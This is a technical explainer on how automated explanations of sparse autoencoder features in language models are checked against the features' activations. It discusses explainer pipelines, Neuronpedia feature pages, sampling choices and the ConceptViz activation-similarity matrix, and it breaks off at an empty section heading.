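# Checking automated explanations of sparse autoencoder features against their activations

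## What a feature, its activations and its explanation are

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites the internal activity of a language model as a sum of a few directions from a large set. Researchers call each unit of the SAE, together with its direction, a feature. A single SAE can have a million features, too many to study by hand, so a second language model writes a short explanation of each one, such as "URLs or website references in the text". Many of these explanations are wrong or only partly right. To check an explanation, researchers compare it with the feature's activations, which are numbers that measure how strongly the feature is present at each point in a text.

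### From text to an activation

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers, and a stack of layers rewrites that list step by step until the model can predict the next token from it. The list has 512 entries in Pythia-70M, a very small model studied in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023). A single entry can respond to many different things rather than standing for one concept, as Hussein, Raval and colleagues explain in *Mapping LLMs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025). The usual hypothesis is that the model has more concepts to represent than it has entries.

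An SAE gives this activity more room. Its encoder turns the vector x into a much longer list z, and its decoder turns z back into an approximation of x:

z = ReLU(Wx + b)

x̂ = Dz + c

ReLU replaces every negative number with zero and leaves the rest alone. Each entry of z is the activation of one feature at that token. The matching column of D is the feature's direction, and the decoder rebuilds x by multiplying each direction by its activation and adding up the results, plus a constant vector c. (Papers often call the entries of x "activations" too, which invites confusion.)

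Suppose a model represents a token with just three numbers, x = (0.5, 2, −1), and one feature has the row (0.2, 0.9, −0.4) in W and the entry −1.5 in b. Multiplying the pairs and summing gives 0.1 + 1.8 + 0.4 = 2.3. Adding −1.5 leaves 0.8, which is positive, so the activation is 0.8. If the feature's direction is (0, 0.8, −0.6), the decoder adds 0.8 times that, or (0, 0.64, −0.48), to its reconstruction, and the other features and c have to supply the rest of x. If the next token's vector is (1, 0.5, 1), the products sum to 0.25, and adding −1.5 gives −1.25. ReLU turns this into zero, so the feature is inactive on that token.

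A feature's activation is usually zero. Training adjusts the SAE's parameters to keep two quantities small: the squared difference between x and x̂, and a penalty on activity in z. Cunningham and colleagues penalised the sum of the activations. In *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), which describes Google's open SAEs for its Gemma 3 models, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues instead penalise the number of non-zero activations. They also replace ReLU with a variant called JumpReLU, which sets to zero any value below a positive threshold that the SAE learns for each feature. (A threshold of 1 would have set the toy feature's activation to zero on both tokens.) Their SAEs for a single layer range from about 16,000 features (usually 16,384) to about a million, with targets of 10 to 150 non-zero activations per token. Even at 150, a million-feature SAE leaves more than 99.98% of its features at zero on a typical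 token.

Training rewards an SAE for rebuilding x from few features, whether or not each feature matches something a person would recognise. McDougall and colleagues therefore say "latent" instead of "feature", to distinguish the learned unit from the concept that the language model may contain.

### How a language model writes the explanation

The practice of asking a language model what a unit does dates to 2023, when OpenAI researchers had GPT-4 explain single neurons in GPT-2. Cunningham and colleagues applied the method to SAE features. Their results for the first five features of one layer are fairly typical of such explanations. One explanation was "legal terms and court case references". Another, "actions performed by a subject or object", was broad enough to fit much of English, and predictions made from it correlated slightly negatively with the real activations.

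In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) turned the procedure into an open-source pipeline. They ran the language model and its SAE over 10 million tokens of text, in stretches of 256 tokens, and stored the non-zero activations. For each feature, they picked 40 activating examples of 32 tokens each (the choice of examples matters a good deal) and put them into a prompt for the explainer, Llama 3.1 70B Instruct. The older OpenAI prompt listed one token per line with its activation beside it. The newer prompt, from the research group EleutherAI, leaves the text in its natural form, puts delimiters around the active tokens and lists their activation strengths after each example. For snippets such as "were forced to retreat" and "want to quickly circle back", the explanation might be that the feature responds to prepositions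 and verbs of directional movement, often with a sense of return or reversal.

At this rate a million explanations cost about $200, but Paulo and colleagues expect the pipeline to do badly on features whose pattern spans more than 32 tokens.

A feature can also appear dead only because the corpus lacks text that would activate it. In one SAE with 131,000 features, an average of 15% of the features in a layer never activated anywhere in the 10 million tokens, so an explainer would have had no activations to work from. That share fell to 5% when the stretches of text were lengthened to 1,024 tokens, and to 1% when the stretches were kept short but the text was closer to the SAE's training data.

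### Explainers that look beyond the activating text

A feature also has consequences. When it is active, its direction becomes part of the vector from which the model predicts the next token, and so makes some tokens more likely. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, estimate which ones with a single matrix multiplication:

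w = U · LayerNorm(v)

Here v is the feature's direction, LayerNorm is the model's final rescaling step, and U is the matrix the model uses to convert its last vector into a score for every token in its vocabulary. The feature's promoted tokens are those with the highest entries in w. One feature in the study activates mainly on sentences about business competition, while its promoted tokens concern war. Together, these sentences and tokens suggest trade wars and bidding wars, which neither would suggest alone. Explanations that drew on both kinds of evidence were generally best at predicting both what activates a feature and what it does to the output. On Gemma 2, the gain over the best single method was 6–10%.

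Lin (2025), in *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method*, built an explainer along these lines for Neuronpedia, the public site that hosts most of the explanations people read. According to Neuronpedia's *np_max-act-logits* page, the explainer receives 24 tokens of text around each strongest activation, the top ten promoted tokens, and a list of the tokens that come immediately after the strongest activations. Lin's examples come from transcoders, which are similar to SAEs but approximate one component of a model. For one feature, the older explainer had produced a mix of locations, political words and code, while the new one gave "cities" because the promoted tokens were all cities. For another, the older explanation was "citation numbers", but the token after the strongest activation was always "8", and the new explanation is "say 8". The promoted tokens for that second feature had nothing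 to do with the number, so no single source of evidence is reliable across features. Lin concedes that an explainer working mostly from lists may miss subtle patterns in longer texts.

Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SAEVerbalizer*, drop the activating texts altogether. Their explainer is a Gemma 3 model with a fixed prompt ending in "The target concept is:". At one chosen layer they add the feature's direction to the vectors of the last four tokens of the prompt:

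h′ = h + α · n · v

In this formula, h is the original vector, v is the direction scaled to length one, n is the average length of the vectors at those positions, and α is a strength setting, 0.2 by default. The later layers process the altered vectors, and the model completes the sentence with an explanation. Gemma can hardly do this without extra training, so Meng and colleagues trained the layers above the insertion point on up to 48,000 pairs of directions and explanations. For features outside the training set, a judge model compared the best version's explanations with Neuronpedia's and found that they agreed for 52% and 56% of features in two samples from the whole SAE, and for 80.5% in a sample of the low-numbered features that the SAE's training prioritises.

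The trained verbalizer is fast because it needs no new run over a corpus. Its explanations are weaker independent evidence than they appear. Although it never sees an activating text, it learned from explanations that another model had inferred from activating texts, and its answers were graded against explanations of the same kind. The judge was also lenient, accepting an answer that was only a subset of the reference or strongly associated with it. The verbalizer's explanation sometimes seems better than the existing one. For one feature, Neuronpedia has "lasting, enduring, eternal states" and the verbalizer gives "forever", which is the token with the strongest activation every time. Meng and colleagues still advise against treating its outputs as verified without independent validation.

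*SAEExplainer* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) starts from a similar design and corrects it using measured activations. The explainer proposes several explanations of a feature, another language model writes texts to fit each one, and the researchers run those texts through the model under study. Each explanation's score is the highest activation of the feature that its texts produce. Further training then teaches the explainer to favour high-scoring explanations over those that sound plausible but whose texts fail to activate the feature.

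### What a feature page contains

By late November 2026 Neuronpedia offered a search over 50 million features and other vectors. Neuronpedia's guide *SAE Features* describes the standard layout of a feature's page. The explanation is at the top left, with a score of up to 100 if someone has computed one. One such score, Neuronpedia's *eleuther_fuzz*, measures how well a model can use the explanation to tell correctly marked tokens from randomly marked ones. The tokens the feature promotes and suppresses are shown below the explanation, along with the texts that activate it most strongly. Users can vote on an explanation, add their own, leave comments, and enter any text to see the feature's activations on it.

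Feature 16204 in an early layer of Gemma 2 2B is a simple case. Its explanation on Neuronpedia, written by GPT-4o mini, is "URLs or website references in the text", and no score is listed. The top promoted tokens are all variants of "www". The feature's density, the share of tokens on which it is active, is 0.051%. The page draws on 36,864 prompts of 128 tokens each, or about 4.7 million tokens, so the feature would be active on about 2,400 of them. It may respond to web addresses in general or only to the letters "www". Many addresses don't contain "www", so a user can enter one in the test box and see whether the feature activates.

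Neuronpedia's explanation for feature 68 of the same SAE is "elements related to mathematical notation or structures", but the feature's top promoted tokens all end in an opening square bracket. Brackets occur in program code and citations as well as in mathematics, which is a reason to read the activating texts before relying on the explanation.

Nobody edits most of this material. One recent output on the page for another explainer, Neuronpedia's *np_acts-logits-general*, runs to many paragraphs. The explainer's reasoning never reached a final phrase, and the site stored all of it as the explanation, up to the point where the text breaks off.

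### A hypothesis and a sample of measurements

Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) write in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, that "A feature description is a hypothesis about its behavior." For example, Neuronpedia lists three explanations of one feature in layer 16 of Gemma 2 2B, each from a different explainer: "references to specific individuals or characters in narratives", "that start with capitalized letters" and "names or identifiers". These lead to different predictions. A capitalised "However" at the start of a sentence fits only the explanation about capital letters, and a lower-case username in a log file fits only "names or identifiers". The feature's activations on such texts could rule out some of the explanations.

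Lamsiyah and colleagues grade the support for an explanation. They count selected activating examples alone as weak evidence. They count correct predictions on unseen texts, both activating and non-activating, as moderate evidence. Stronger evidence comes from testing the explanation on texts chosen to be difficult, and from showing that it distinguishes the feature from similar ones.

Activations are computed, so anyone who runs the same text through the same model and SAE should get the same result, but a feature page covers only the texts that somebody chose to run. Lin and Joseph Bloom, who were then developing Neuronpedia together, gave a similar reason for its test box in *Announcing Neuronpedia*: the strongest recorded examples can mislead, so users need to try new text. He and colleagues report an example from Gemma 2 9B. Neuronpedia's explanation of one feature concerned coding syntax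 and web development, and a text written to fit it produced an activation of 0. Their own explanation named the programming language Dart and some of its libraries, and a text written to fit that one produced 135.54. They list the feature's maximum as 80.589, which probably comes from the stored examples. If so, the new text activated the feature far more strongly than any of them.

Meng and colleagues read through 200 randomly chosen features from one SAE for Gemma 3 27B. For 155 of them, the top activating texts had no coherent pattern in common. Neuronpedia's explanation was accurate for 23 of the remaining 45 and inaccurate for 22. These results cover one SAE, judged only on its strongest examples, and other SAEs may do better. The 22 inaccurate explanations could have been replaced with better ones, but it is not clear that any short phrase would have been right for the 155 features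 with no coherent pattern.

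## Which activating examples are shown, and what they leave out

A feature page shows only a small fraction of a feature's activations. On Neuronpedia, feature 1633 in layer 16 of Gemma 2 2B has a density of 0.469%, or about 22,000 active tokens in the site's sample. The 20 strongest examples represent fewer than one in a thousand of these. The page's explanations include "sections related to system specifications and job details" and "details and labels", and either could fit those 20 examples but be wrong about most of the rest.

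Explainers also often work from a feature's strongest activations. *Circuit Insights* (2025) notes that Neuronpedia has not documented in detail how it generated its explanations, but the OpenAI method behind them selects the strongest examples. Another method in the paper, MaxAct\*, draws 15 texts at random from a feature's 1,000 strongest activations. For feature 1633, those 1,000 would be only the top 4.5% of activations.

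### Sampling from every level of activation

The alternative is quantile sampling. A researcher sorts all of a feature's non-zero activations by strength, divides them into groups of equal size, and takes the same number of examples from each. With ten groups, or deciles, a prompt of 40 examples has four from each.

Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, instead divided the range of activations into 11 evenly spaced intervals between zero and the feature's maximum. They looked at weaker activations because many neurons seem to have a single meaning in their strongest examples, but their weaker examples reveal that they are polysemantic, meaning they respond to two or more unrelated patterns.

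Sampling by quantiles and sampling by even intervals can give very different examples. Suppose a feature has 1,000 activations, of which 700 lie between 0 and 1 and the other 300 are spread between 1 and 10. If the prompt contains 40 examples, four from each decile, then 28 are weak because seven of the ten deciles lie below 1. A random draw would also contain 28 weak examples on average. With four examples from each of ten equal-width intervals, only four would be weak. Quantile sampling therefore gives a better picture of typical activations but includes fewer of the rare strong ones.

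### What explainers make of each sample

Paulo and colleagues compared three ways of choosing an explainer's examples, using more than 500 features from an SAE for Gemma 2 9B. They scored each explanation on 100 activating texts, ten from each decile, and 100 non-activating ones. Besides fuzzing, they used detection, which tests whether a scorer can pick out activating texts, and an embedding score, for which a small model measures how similar each text is to the explanation. These are the median scores:

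| Examples shown to the explainer | Fuzzing | Detection | Embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest only | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Random | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| Same number from each quantile | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| None (a random explanation) | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

The differences are small compared with the spread among features. For explanations written from only the strongest activating examples, the middle half of the fuzzing scores runs from 0.64 to 0.83. These explanations even get higher embedding scores, perhaps because a short, topical phrase is easier to match with a text than a long, qualified one.

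The trade-off is clearer when the results are broken down by decile. Explanations written from the strongest examples were more concise and better at ruling out non-activating texts, but worse at recognising weaker activations. Accuracy fell in the lower deciles for every kind of explanation, and it fell most for those written from the strongest examples. A test that used only strong activations would have missed this. Paulo and colleagues criticise the common practice of both writing and scoring explanations with examples near the top of the activation range.

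The explanations of two of their features went wrong in opposite ways. For one feature, the strongest examples led to an explanation about buffers, things that separate or protect one thing from another. Sampling from the whole distribution added "buff", "buffs" and the television show *Buffy*, and the fuzzing score rose from 0.80 to 0.95. The feature probably responds to the letters "buff" more than to the idea of protection.

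For the other feature, the explanation written from the strongest examples was "Descriptions of food or events where food is involved", with frequent mention of leftovers. It scored 0.89 on both fuzzing and detection. The explanation written from the random sample was a vague one about tokens near prepositions, articles and words for possession or quantity. It scored 0.57 on fuzzing and 0.54 on detection, barely better than chance. The food explanation did well on texts from all ten deciles, so the pattern must have been present in most of the weaker examples too, but the explainer did not identify it there. Writing one explanation from each sample and keeping the one that scored higher across the deciles would have given the better result for both features.

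Increasing the number of examples shown from 10 to 40 raised the median fuzzing score from 0.73 to 0.76, but showing 60 brought no further improvement (0.75).

### The "board" feature

A good explanation of a feature's strong activations can fit its weak ones poorly. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski et al., 2024) examines such a feature in a two-layer language model. The SAE reconstructs the output of an attention layer, which moves information from earlier tokens to later ones. The feature is involved in induction, in which a model predicts that an earlier sequence will repeat. If a text contains "blackboard" and later "black", the model predicts "board", and the feature activates on the second "black".

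Kissane and colleagues first tried to rule out simpler explanations. The feature might have responded to any repeated pair of tokens, so they gave the model a random sequence of tokens twice. The feature activated only where "board" was due to repeat. It might also have been active whenever the model confidently predicted "board", so they wrote a sentence about a student running fingernails down a "chalk", where "board" is the obvious next token. The feature did not activate. When they mentioned a chalkboard earlier in the sentence, it did.

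They then wrote a simple program, which they call a proxy, to flag every token that fits the pattern, and compared its output with the feature's activations. High in the range, nearly every activation fitted. Lower down, there were many apparent false positives: tokens on which the feature was active although the program had found no "board" induction. (The feature was also silent on 68 tokens in a million that did fit the pattern.)

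Kissane and colleagues give three reasons for the false positives:

- The proxy is imperfect. Some activations of medium strength turned out to be looser cases of "board" induction that the program had missed.
- The SAE is too small. It has about 16,000 features, while the model's vocabulary alone has 50,000 tokens. If the model has more concepts than the SAE has features, the SAE may represent a missing concept by combining several features made for other things.
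- The model may store its concepts in superposition, which means along directions that are not at right angles to one another. Activity along one direction then registers faintly on others.

Of the three possibilities, only the imperfect proxy has direct evidence, which comes from reading the texts. It is also the only one that would leave the explanation fully intact, because a small SAE or superposition would mean that the feature really does activate on other things. A small SAE is still plausible. The same SAE had 586 candidate induction features, and 450 of them passed a test of whether they behaved like the "board" feature, each for its own token. If a model had one such feature for every token in its vocabulary, capturing them all would require a much larger SAE.

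Another measurement suggests that the weak activations are less specific to "board". Kissane and colleagues traced how much each earlier token in a text contributed to the feature's activation. Earlier "board" tokens accounted for most of the variation overall, and for more than 99.9% of it among activations above 5.

### Whether the weak activations matter

Bricken and colleagues had run into the same problem with a feature for Arabic script in a one-layer model. Arabic makes up 0.13% of the model's training tokens and 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active. The Arabic share of these tokens rises with activation strength, from 25% when the feature is barely active to 98% when the activation is above 5.

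They defend this by arguing that large activations matter most because these affect the model's predictions most. An activation of 8 adds 16 times as much of the feature's direction as an activation of 0.5. In a one-layer model, the effect on the scores for the next token is also proportional to the activation, apart from a rescaling step.

An expected-value plot takes this into account. An ordinary histogram counts every active token once, while an expected-value plot weights each token by its activation. Adding up the whole plot gives the share of the feature's total activation that fits the explanation:

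share = Σ aₜmₜ / Σ aₜ

Here aₜ is the activation on token t, and mₜ is 1 if the token fits the explanation and 0 otherwise. Suppose a feature has an activation of 0.5 on 900 tokens, a quarter of them Arabic, and an activation of 8 on 100 tokens, 98 of them Arabic. Arabic tokens then make up 32% of the active tokens but 72% of the total activation. For both the real Arabic feature and the "board" feature, most of the total activation came from texts that fitted the explanation.

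Kissane and colleagues also set the "board" feature to zero on its activating examples in 10 million tokens and measured how much worse the model's predictions became. Examples where "board" was the correct next token accounted for 82% of the total decline.

The defence has limits, because weak activations can outweigh strong ones if there are enough of them. With 9,900 weak tokens in the example instead of 900, the weighted share drops from 72% to 35%. The link between activation and effect is also less certain in larger models, where many later layers process the result. Bricken and colleagues say in a footnote that the case for this link in larger models rests on conjecture and heuristic arguments and is not conclusive.

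Some uses of a feature depend on whether it is active at all. Treating every activation of the Arabic feature as a sign of Arabic would be wrong for three-quarters of the tokens on which it is barely active, even if those tokens have little effect on the output. An activation threshold would reduce these errors, but it would also miss any real Arabic below it.

The plot also requires a way to decide which tokens fit the explanation. A program can recognise Arabic characters, but Bricken and colleagues point out that no simple program could recognise text about fantasy games, and most features are more like the fantasy games one. For these they relied on a human annotator, who scored 412 activation intervals across 162 features and neurons and found the higher intervals more consistent with the overall explanation. The researchers suggest that this pattern could occur when a feature's direction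 is slightly off from the ideal one.

### Texts outside the sample

Quantile sampling covers every level of activation in the sample, but it can't include text that nobody ran through the model. Neuronpedia's 128-token segments for the Gemma 2 2B SAEs total 4.7 million tokens, and those on a Neuronpedia page for Gemma 2 9B total only 3.1 million. Projects differ in how much computing they choose to do. OpenMOSS's software guide *Analyze SAEs* shows example output for a feature analysed over 473 million tokens, about a hundred times as many as in the Gemma 2 2B sample.

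A small corpus is most limiting for rare features. A feature that is active on one token in a million would appear about five times in 4.7 million tokens, which is too few to fill ten deciles. In the 131,000-feature SAE that Paulo and colleagues studied, an average of 30% of the features in a layer were active at most 200 times in 10 million tokens, compared with only around 10% for a 16,000-feature SAE of the same model. They take this as a sign that the larger SAE had learned more features specific to its training data. SAEs that make finer distinctions therefore need larger samples.

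The length of the segments also matters. The Gemma 2 2B SAE was trained on stretches of 1,024 tokens, but the segments on its feature pages are 128 tokens long. A feature that depends on something 500 tokens earlier cannot activate properly in them.

Explainers may be given even less context. Neuronpedia gives its *np_max-act-logits* explainer 24-token snippets. If "blackboard" came 60 tokens before the second "black", a snippet around the second "black" would not include "board", and the explainer might reasonably label the feature as being about the colour. Kissane and colleagues also describe a feature that stays active through almost all of a text about pets. Many 24-token snippets of such a text would not mention an animal.

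Paulo and colleagues found that changing snippet length made little difference to the scores. That result is an average over hundreds of features, most of which can be explained well from 32 tokens, so it could easily hide a minority that need longer snippets.

A short snippet can also fit several explanations. For one feature in the first layer of Gemma 2 2B, Neuronpedia displays the text "study population was non-consecutively included". From the strongest activations, one explainer model produced the explanation "con" and another produced "science/tech". The displayed text fits both, and a recipe containing "consecutively" or a scientific abstract without it would help to decide between them.

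### One BERT unit on three datasets

The dataset's influence was clear before anyone applied SAEs to language models at scale. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) studied single units in BERT's final layer. They ran 624,712 sentences from four datasets through the model and looked at the ten sentences from each dataset that activated each unit most strongly.

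The top-activating sentences for unit 221 differed by dataset. Those from Quora were questions about the meaning of songs. Those from a set of Wikipedia passages began with dates and described events, such as a pilot ramming a German bomber in 1940. Those from novels described characters taking things out of a pocket or briefcase. Someone who saw only one of these lists would have explained the unit confidently. Bolukbasi and colleagues found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per unit among the units they annotated.

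They trace the effect partly to the datasets, which occupy separate regions of BERT's sentence-vector space. A simple classifier could identify a sentence's dataset from its vector. BERT also places similar sentences close together, so the sentences furthest along almost any direction tend to resemble one another. Random directions produced patterns about as often as real units did. Both annotators found a pattern in 27 of 33 sets for random directions and in 20 of 25 sets for units.

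Bolukbasi and colleagues tested whether the frequency of a given word rose or fell steadily with a unit's activation. This was true of 23–30% of the pairs of words and units within a single dataset, but only 1.9% in all four datasets.

SAE features may be less prone to this illusion. A BERT unit has some value for every sentence, so some sentences must rank highest, while an SAE feature is zero on most tokens. Neuronpedia's examples for Gemma 2 also come from the Pile, which contains many kinds of text and is therefore safer than Quora alone. Even so, a pattern in the top examples may reflect the choice of texts as much as the feature, and the only way to tell is to test the feature on text from other sources.

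### Readers who find patterns

Bolukbasi and colleagues also tested the annotators by mixing in sets of ten randomly chosen sentences without telling them which sets were random. Two annotators read each set. Both reported a pattern in 4 of the 29 random sets, and only one did in another 11, so at least one annotator found a pattern in just over half of them. Some of these patterns may have been real, since sentences from one dataset often share a topic. Annotators also differed in how many patterns they reported, with one averaging 0.56 per set and another 1.6.

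Stricter rules can reduce the problem. Kissane and colleagues counted a feature as interpretable only if they saw a clear pattern in all 20 of the strongest examples and throughout a random selection of weaker ones. They still expected some polysemantic features to pass and some abstract ones to fail. The two raters had also co-written the paper, and they inspected only 30 features per SAE, so a result of 80% for one layer has a confidence interval from 61% to 92%.

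Human readers don't necessarily write better explanations than a model. Paulo and colleagues compared the two on 100 features. The human explanations had a median fuzzing score of 0.75 and a detection score of 0.74, compared with 0.76 and 0.74 for Llama 3.1 70B. Random sets of texts like those in the BERT study would be a useful control for both, because they show how often each reports a pattern in texts that no feature selected.

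## Comparing an explanation with activations, one text at a time

A person or a program still has to compare a feature's activating examples with its explanation, even when the examples are well chosen. Most of the texts may fit the explanation, but the few that don't often show what the feature actually responds to. *ConceptViz* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that helps people find these exceptions. For each text, it compares how strongly the feature activates with how closely the text resembles the explanation in meaning.

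### The activation-similarity matrix

ConceptViz covers SAEs for all 26 layers of Gemma 2 2B, each with 16,384 features. It takes its explanations and 128-token text segments from Neuronpedia. When a user opens a feature, the tool samples segments from different activation levels and plots each one on what Li and colleagues call an activation-similarity matrix.

To do this, it first passes the explanation and every segment through an embedding model, which turns a text into a vector so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. The model is OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large, and its vectors have 3,072 entries. The tool then calculates the cosine similarity between the explanation's vector e and each segment's vector s:

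similarity = (e · s) / (|e| |s|)

The numerator is the sum of the products of matching entries, and the denominator is the product of the two vectors' lengths. The similarity is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.

Each segment also has a maximum activation, the highest value the feature reaches on any of its tokens. The tool ranks the segments once by similarity and once by maximum activation, then plots one rank against the other, with the most similar segments on the right and the most strongly activating ones at the top.

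Li and colleagues expect the segments that most resemble a good explanation to activate the feature most strongly, so the points should lie near the diagonal from bottom left to top right. A segment in the upper left activates the feature strongly but bears little resemblance to the explanation. It may be an unexplained activation, a text that activates the feature but does not fit the explanation. A segment in the lower right resembles the explanation but activates the feature weakly or not at all. It may be a missing activation, a text that fits the explanation but does not activate the feature.

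Both terms are relative to an explanation. If someone rewrites the explanation, an unexplained activation can become an ordinary example even though the feature hasn't changed.

The plot only suggests where to look, so the tool lets users select a group of points, see which tokens had the highest activations in those segments, and open the full text.

### Six segments with invented numbers

Suppose a feature has the explanation "references to birds". The feature, texts and numbers in this table are invented. Rank 1 is the highest.

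| Segment | Maximum activation | Activation rank | Similarity | Similarity rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. The crane lifted a steel beam onto the roof | 9.4 | 1 | 0.14 | 5 |
| B. A crane waded through the marsh | 8.8 | 2 | 0.52 | 2 |
| C. Two cranes nested beside the lake | 7.9 | 3 | 0.47 | 3 |
| D. She craned her neck to see the stage | 2.3 | 4 | 0.19 | 4 |
| E. The loan has a fixed interest rate | 0.6 | 5 | 0.08 | 6 |
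| F. Sparrows and finches gathered at the feeder | 0 | 6 | 0.58 | 1 |

Segments B and C are about birds and activate the feature strongly, so they lie on the diagonal near the top right. Segment A, in the upper left, has the strongest activation but is about a building site, so it is an unexplained activation. Segment F, in the lower right, resembles the explanation most closely but does not activate the feature, so it is a missing activation.

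Someone who read only B and C would have no reason to doubt the explanation. Adding A and F makes "the word 'crane'" a much better candidate, since it fits A, B and C and correctly excludes F.

Segment D is easier to overlook. It has nothing to do with birds, so it also meets the definition of an unexplained activation, but it lies on the diagonal because it ranks fourth on both lists. E, a text about a loan on which the feature is weakly active, is also close to the diagonal. The matrix compares only rankings, and a text can rank the same on both lists without fitting the explanation, so points on the lower half of the diagonal are worth opening too.

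### A plant that was a factory

Li and colleagues describe two sessions in which experts used ConceptViz. In the first, the expert looked for features related to plants. ConceptViz embeds a search query in the same way as the explanations and returns the features whose explanations are closest to it. The expert chose the SAE for layer 4 and then feature 983, whose explanation is "references to plants and plant-related topics".

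The evidence mostly supported this. The tokens with the highest activations, and the ones the feature promotes, were forms of the word itself, such as "plants" and "planted". But one segment in the matrix had a high activation and a low similarity. The user opened it, found that "plant" meant a factory, and concluded that the feature mainly recognises the word "plant" but also associates it with botany.

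The factory segment is good evidence for the first part of that conclusion, because the botanical explanation cannot account for it. The second part is less certain, because a feature that responded only to the letters would also have mostly botanical examples if the corpus mostly used "plant" in that sense. The user's new test text also contained the word "plant". A passage about ferns and mosses without the word would have been more informative, as would two matched sentences, one about a garden and one about a factory. The user also amplified the feature while the model continued a sentence about a beautiful garden. The continuations became more botanical, but the industrial sense was unlikely to appear after a prompt about a garden.

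### Harry Potter and Hercules

In the other session, the user searched for "superhero" and found feature 6610 in layer 11, whose explanation is "references to superhero characters and their narratives". The user then typed in several texts about superheroes, and the feature activated strongly on the names.

The user then selected tokens such as "Superman" and "Batman" and asked the tool for other features that were active on them. Because this search uses activations, it can find features whose explanations never mention superheroes. The search returned feature 12945, which activated strongly on text about so many unrelated subjects that the user saw no clear meaning in it. It also returned feature 9638, which seemed to be about heroic films, based on its most active tokens. This feature activated on Harry Potter but not on Hercules or Sun Wukong, the Monkey King of Chinese legend. The user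 decided that 9638 is specific to characters from entertainment franchises, while 6610 represents heroes in general.

If the explanation of 9638 had been "heroes", the feature should have activated on the texts about Hercules and Sun Wukong. Its failure to do so fits the explanation "characters from entertainment franchises". But Hercules is also the hero of a Disney film, so a sentence about the film would help to show whether the feature responds to particular names or to the kind of story. The claim about 6610 has less support because it depends on whether that feature activates on Hercules and Sun Wukong, which Li and colleagues do not discuss.

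In this session, the decisive texts came from the user rather than the matrix. The user had to think of heroes who might be exceptions and type them in.

### What the user study measured

Li and colleagues also tested ConceptViz with 12 undergraduate and master's students in computer science. All had worked on language model research and knew something about SAEs, and three had worked on explaining AI systems. After 20 minutes of training, each participant spent 20 minutes finding the one feature most relevant to "negative emotions". They then had 20 minutes to choose a subject, such as food or history, and to find and validate at least one meaningful feature related to it. They spent the last 20 minutes on a questionnaire and an interview.

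Twelve participants rated their agreement with ten statements on a scale from 1 to 5. The view that contains the matrix averaged 4.42 for helping them understand what features mean, with seven participants agreeing and five strongly agreeing. The view for testing one's own text also averaged 4.42. These were the lowest ratings among the tool's six views, but the highest was only 4.58, a difference of two points when all participants' ratings are added up.

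The 4.42 rating covers the whole view, which includes promoted tokens and a chart of the most active tokens as well as the matrix. One participant praised those other parts. Another, P10, singled out the segments whose activation differed greatly from their similarity, because they showed where the explanation and the feature's behaviour disagreed. Li and colleagues conclude from the study that people should combine several kinds of evidence rather than rely on an explanation or activation patterns alone.

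This is sensible advice, though the factory example supports it better than the ratings do. The study had no control group, so it cannot show whether participants did better with the matrix than with an ordinary list of examples. It also didn't measure whether their interpretations became more correct. A more informative study would give two groups the same features but only one group the matrix, then test both groups' explanations on new text.

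Participants also reached each feature through a search, which limits the errors they could find. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue in *DECODE* that tools of this kind suit targeted exploration but not discovering unknown failures, especially when the explanations are unreliable. If a feature for plants had an explanation about computer code, a search for "plant" would probably miss it.

### When similarity is the wrong measure

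An embedding mostly reflects what a text is about, but many features respond to something else. Suppose a feature activates on tokens ending in "u", and its explanation is "tokens ending in 'u'". Segments containing "menu", "Peru" or "guru" would all activate it, but they share no subject, and none is about tokens or spelling. The segments most similar to the explanation might instead come from an article on linguistics, so the points would be scattered all over the matrix even though the explanation was perfect.

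Real features can be just as narrow. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (Dugan, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) used SAE features to detect AI-written text. The most useful features for recognising AI-written peer reviews included ones with the explanations "the word 'thorough'" and "opening square bracket in list or string literals". A review on any subject can contain an opening bracket.

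Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) estimate how common conceptual features are in *Beyond Token Scale*. They took 1,000 random features from an SAE for the model Qwen3.5-9B-Base and examined ten strongly activating texts for each, all from different documents. A feature passed if at least six of the texts shared a stable concept or function that a surface rule, such as a fixed phrase or a punctuation pattern, could not account for. Only 17.2% passed, compared with 34.8% for an alternative SAE of their own, trained on averages over longer stretches of text. The other 82.8% of features in the first SAE may include some with no clear pattern, as well as features for words and punctuation. Similarity of meaning therefore seems well suited to only a minority of the features in an ordinary SAE.

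Paulo and colleagues' embedding score inspired the similarity measure in ConceptViz, but they found that the score agreed poorly with human judgement. They asked people to rate how well 81 explanations described the activations in 700 texts. The rank correlation with these ratings was 0.32 for the embedding score, compared with 0.59 for detection and 0.69 for fuzzing.

For example, one of their features activates on "plus" in sentences about construction costs and potato bread, and its explanation concerns conjunctions and other words that add or contrast information. A language model that read the explanation could predict fairly well which tokens would be active. But the embedding score was only 0.43, below the 0.5 expected from guessing, because sentences about building work or bread do not resemble a description of conjunctions. A larger embedding model may not solve the problem. Paulo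 and colleagues tried one with 7 billion parameters instead of 400 million, and the scores did not improve significantly, although they say they did not investigate this thoroughly.

The matrix works best when an explanation names a subject but the feature responds to a word, as with feature 983. In another example, from Wang and colleagues, a feature that seems to represent backtracking in a chain of reasoning may respond only to the word "wait", and so activate on "Please wait by the entrance". If the explanation is "backtracking", that sentence should appear in the upper left, where a user would notice it.

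A correct explanation can be harder to judge. If feature 983 had been correctly explained as "the word 'plant'", the explanation's embedding would probably still have been closer to gardening than to manufacturing. The factory segment could then have ended up in the same corner, and a user might have wrongly rejected the explanation.

### Long segments and forced ranks

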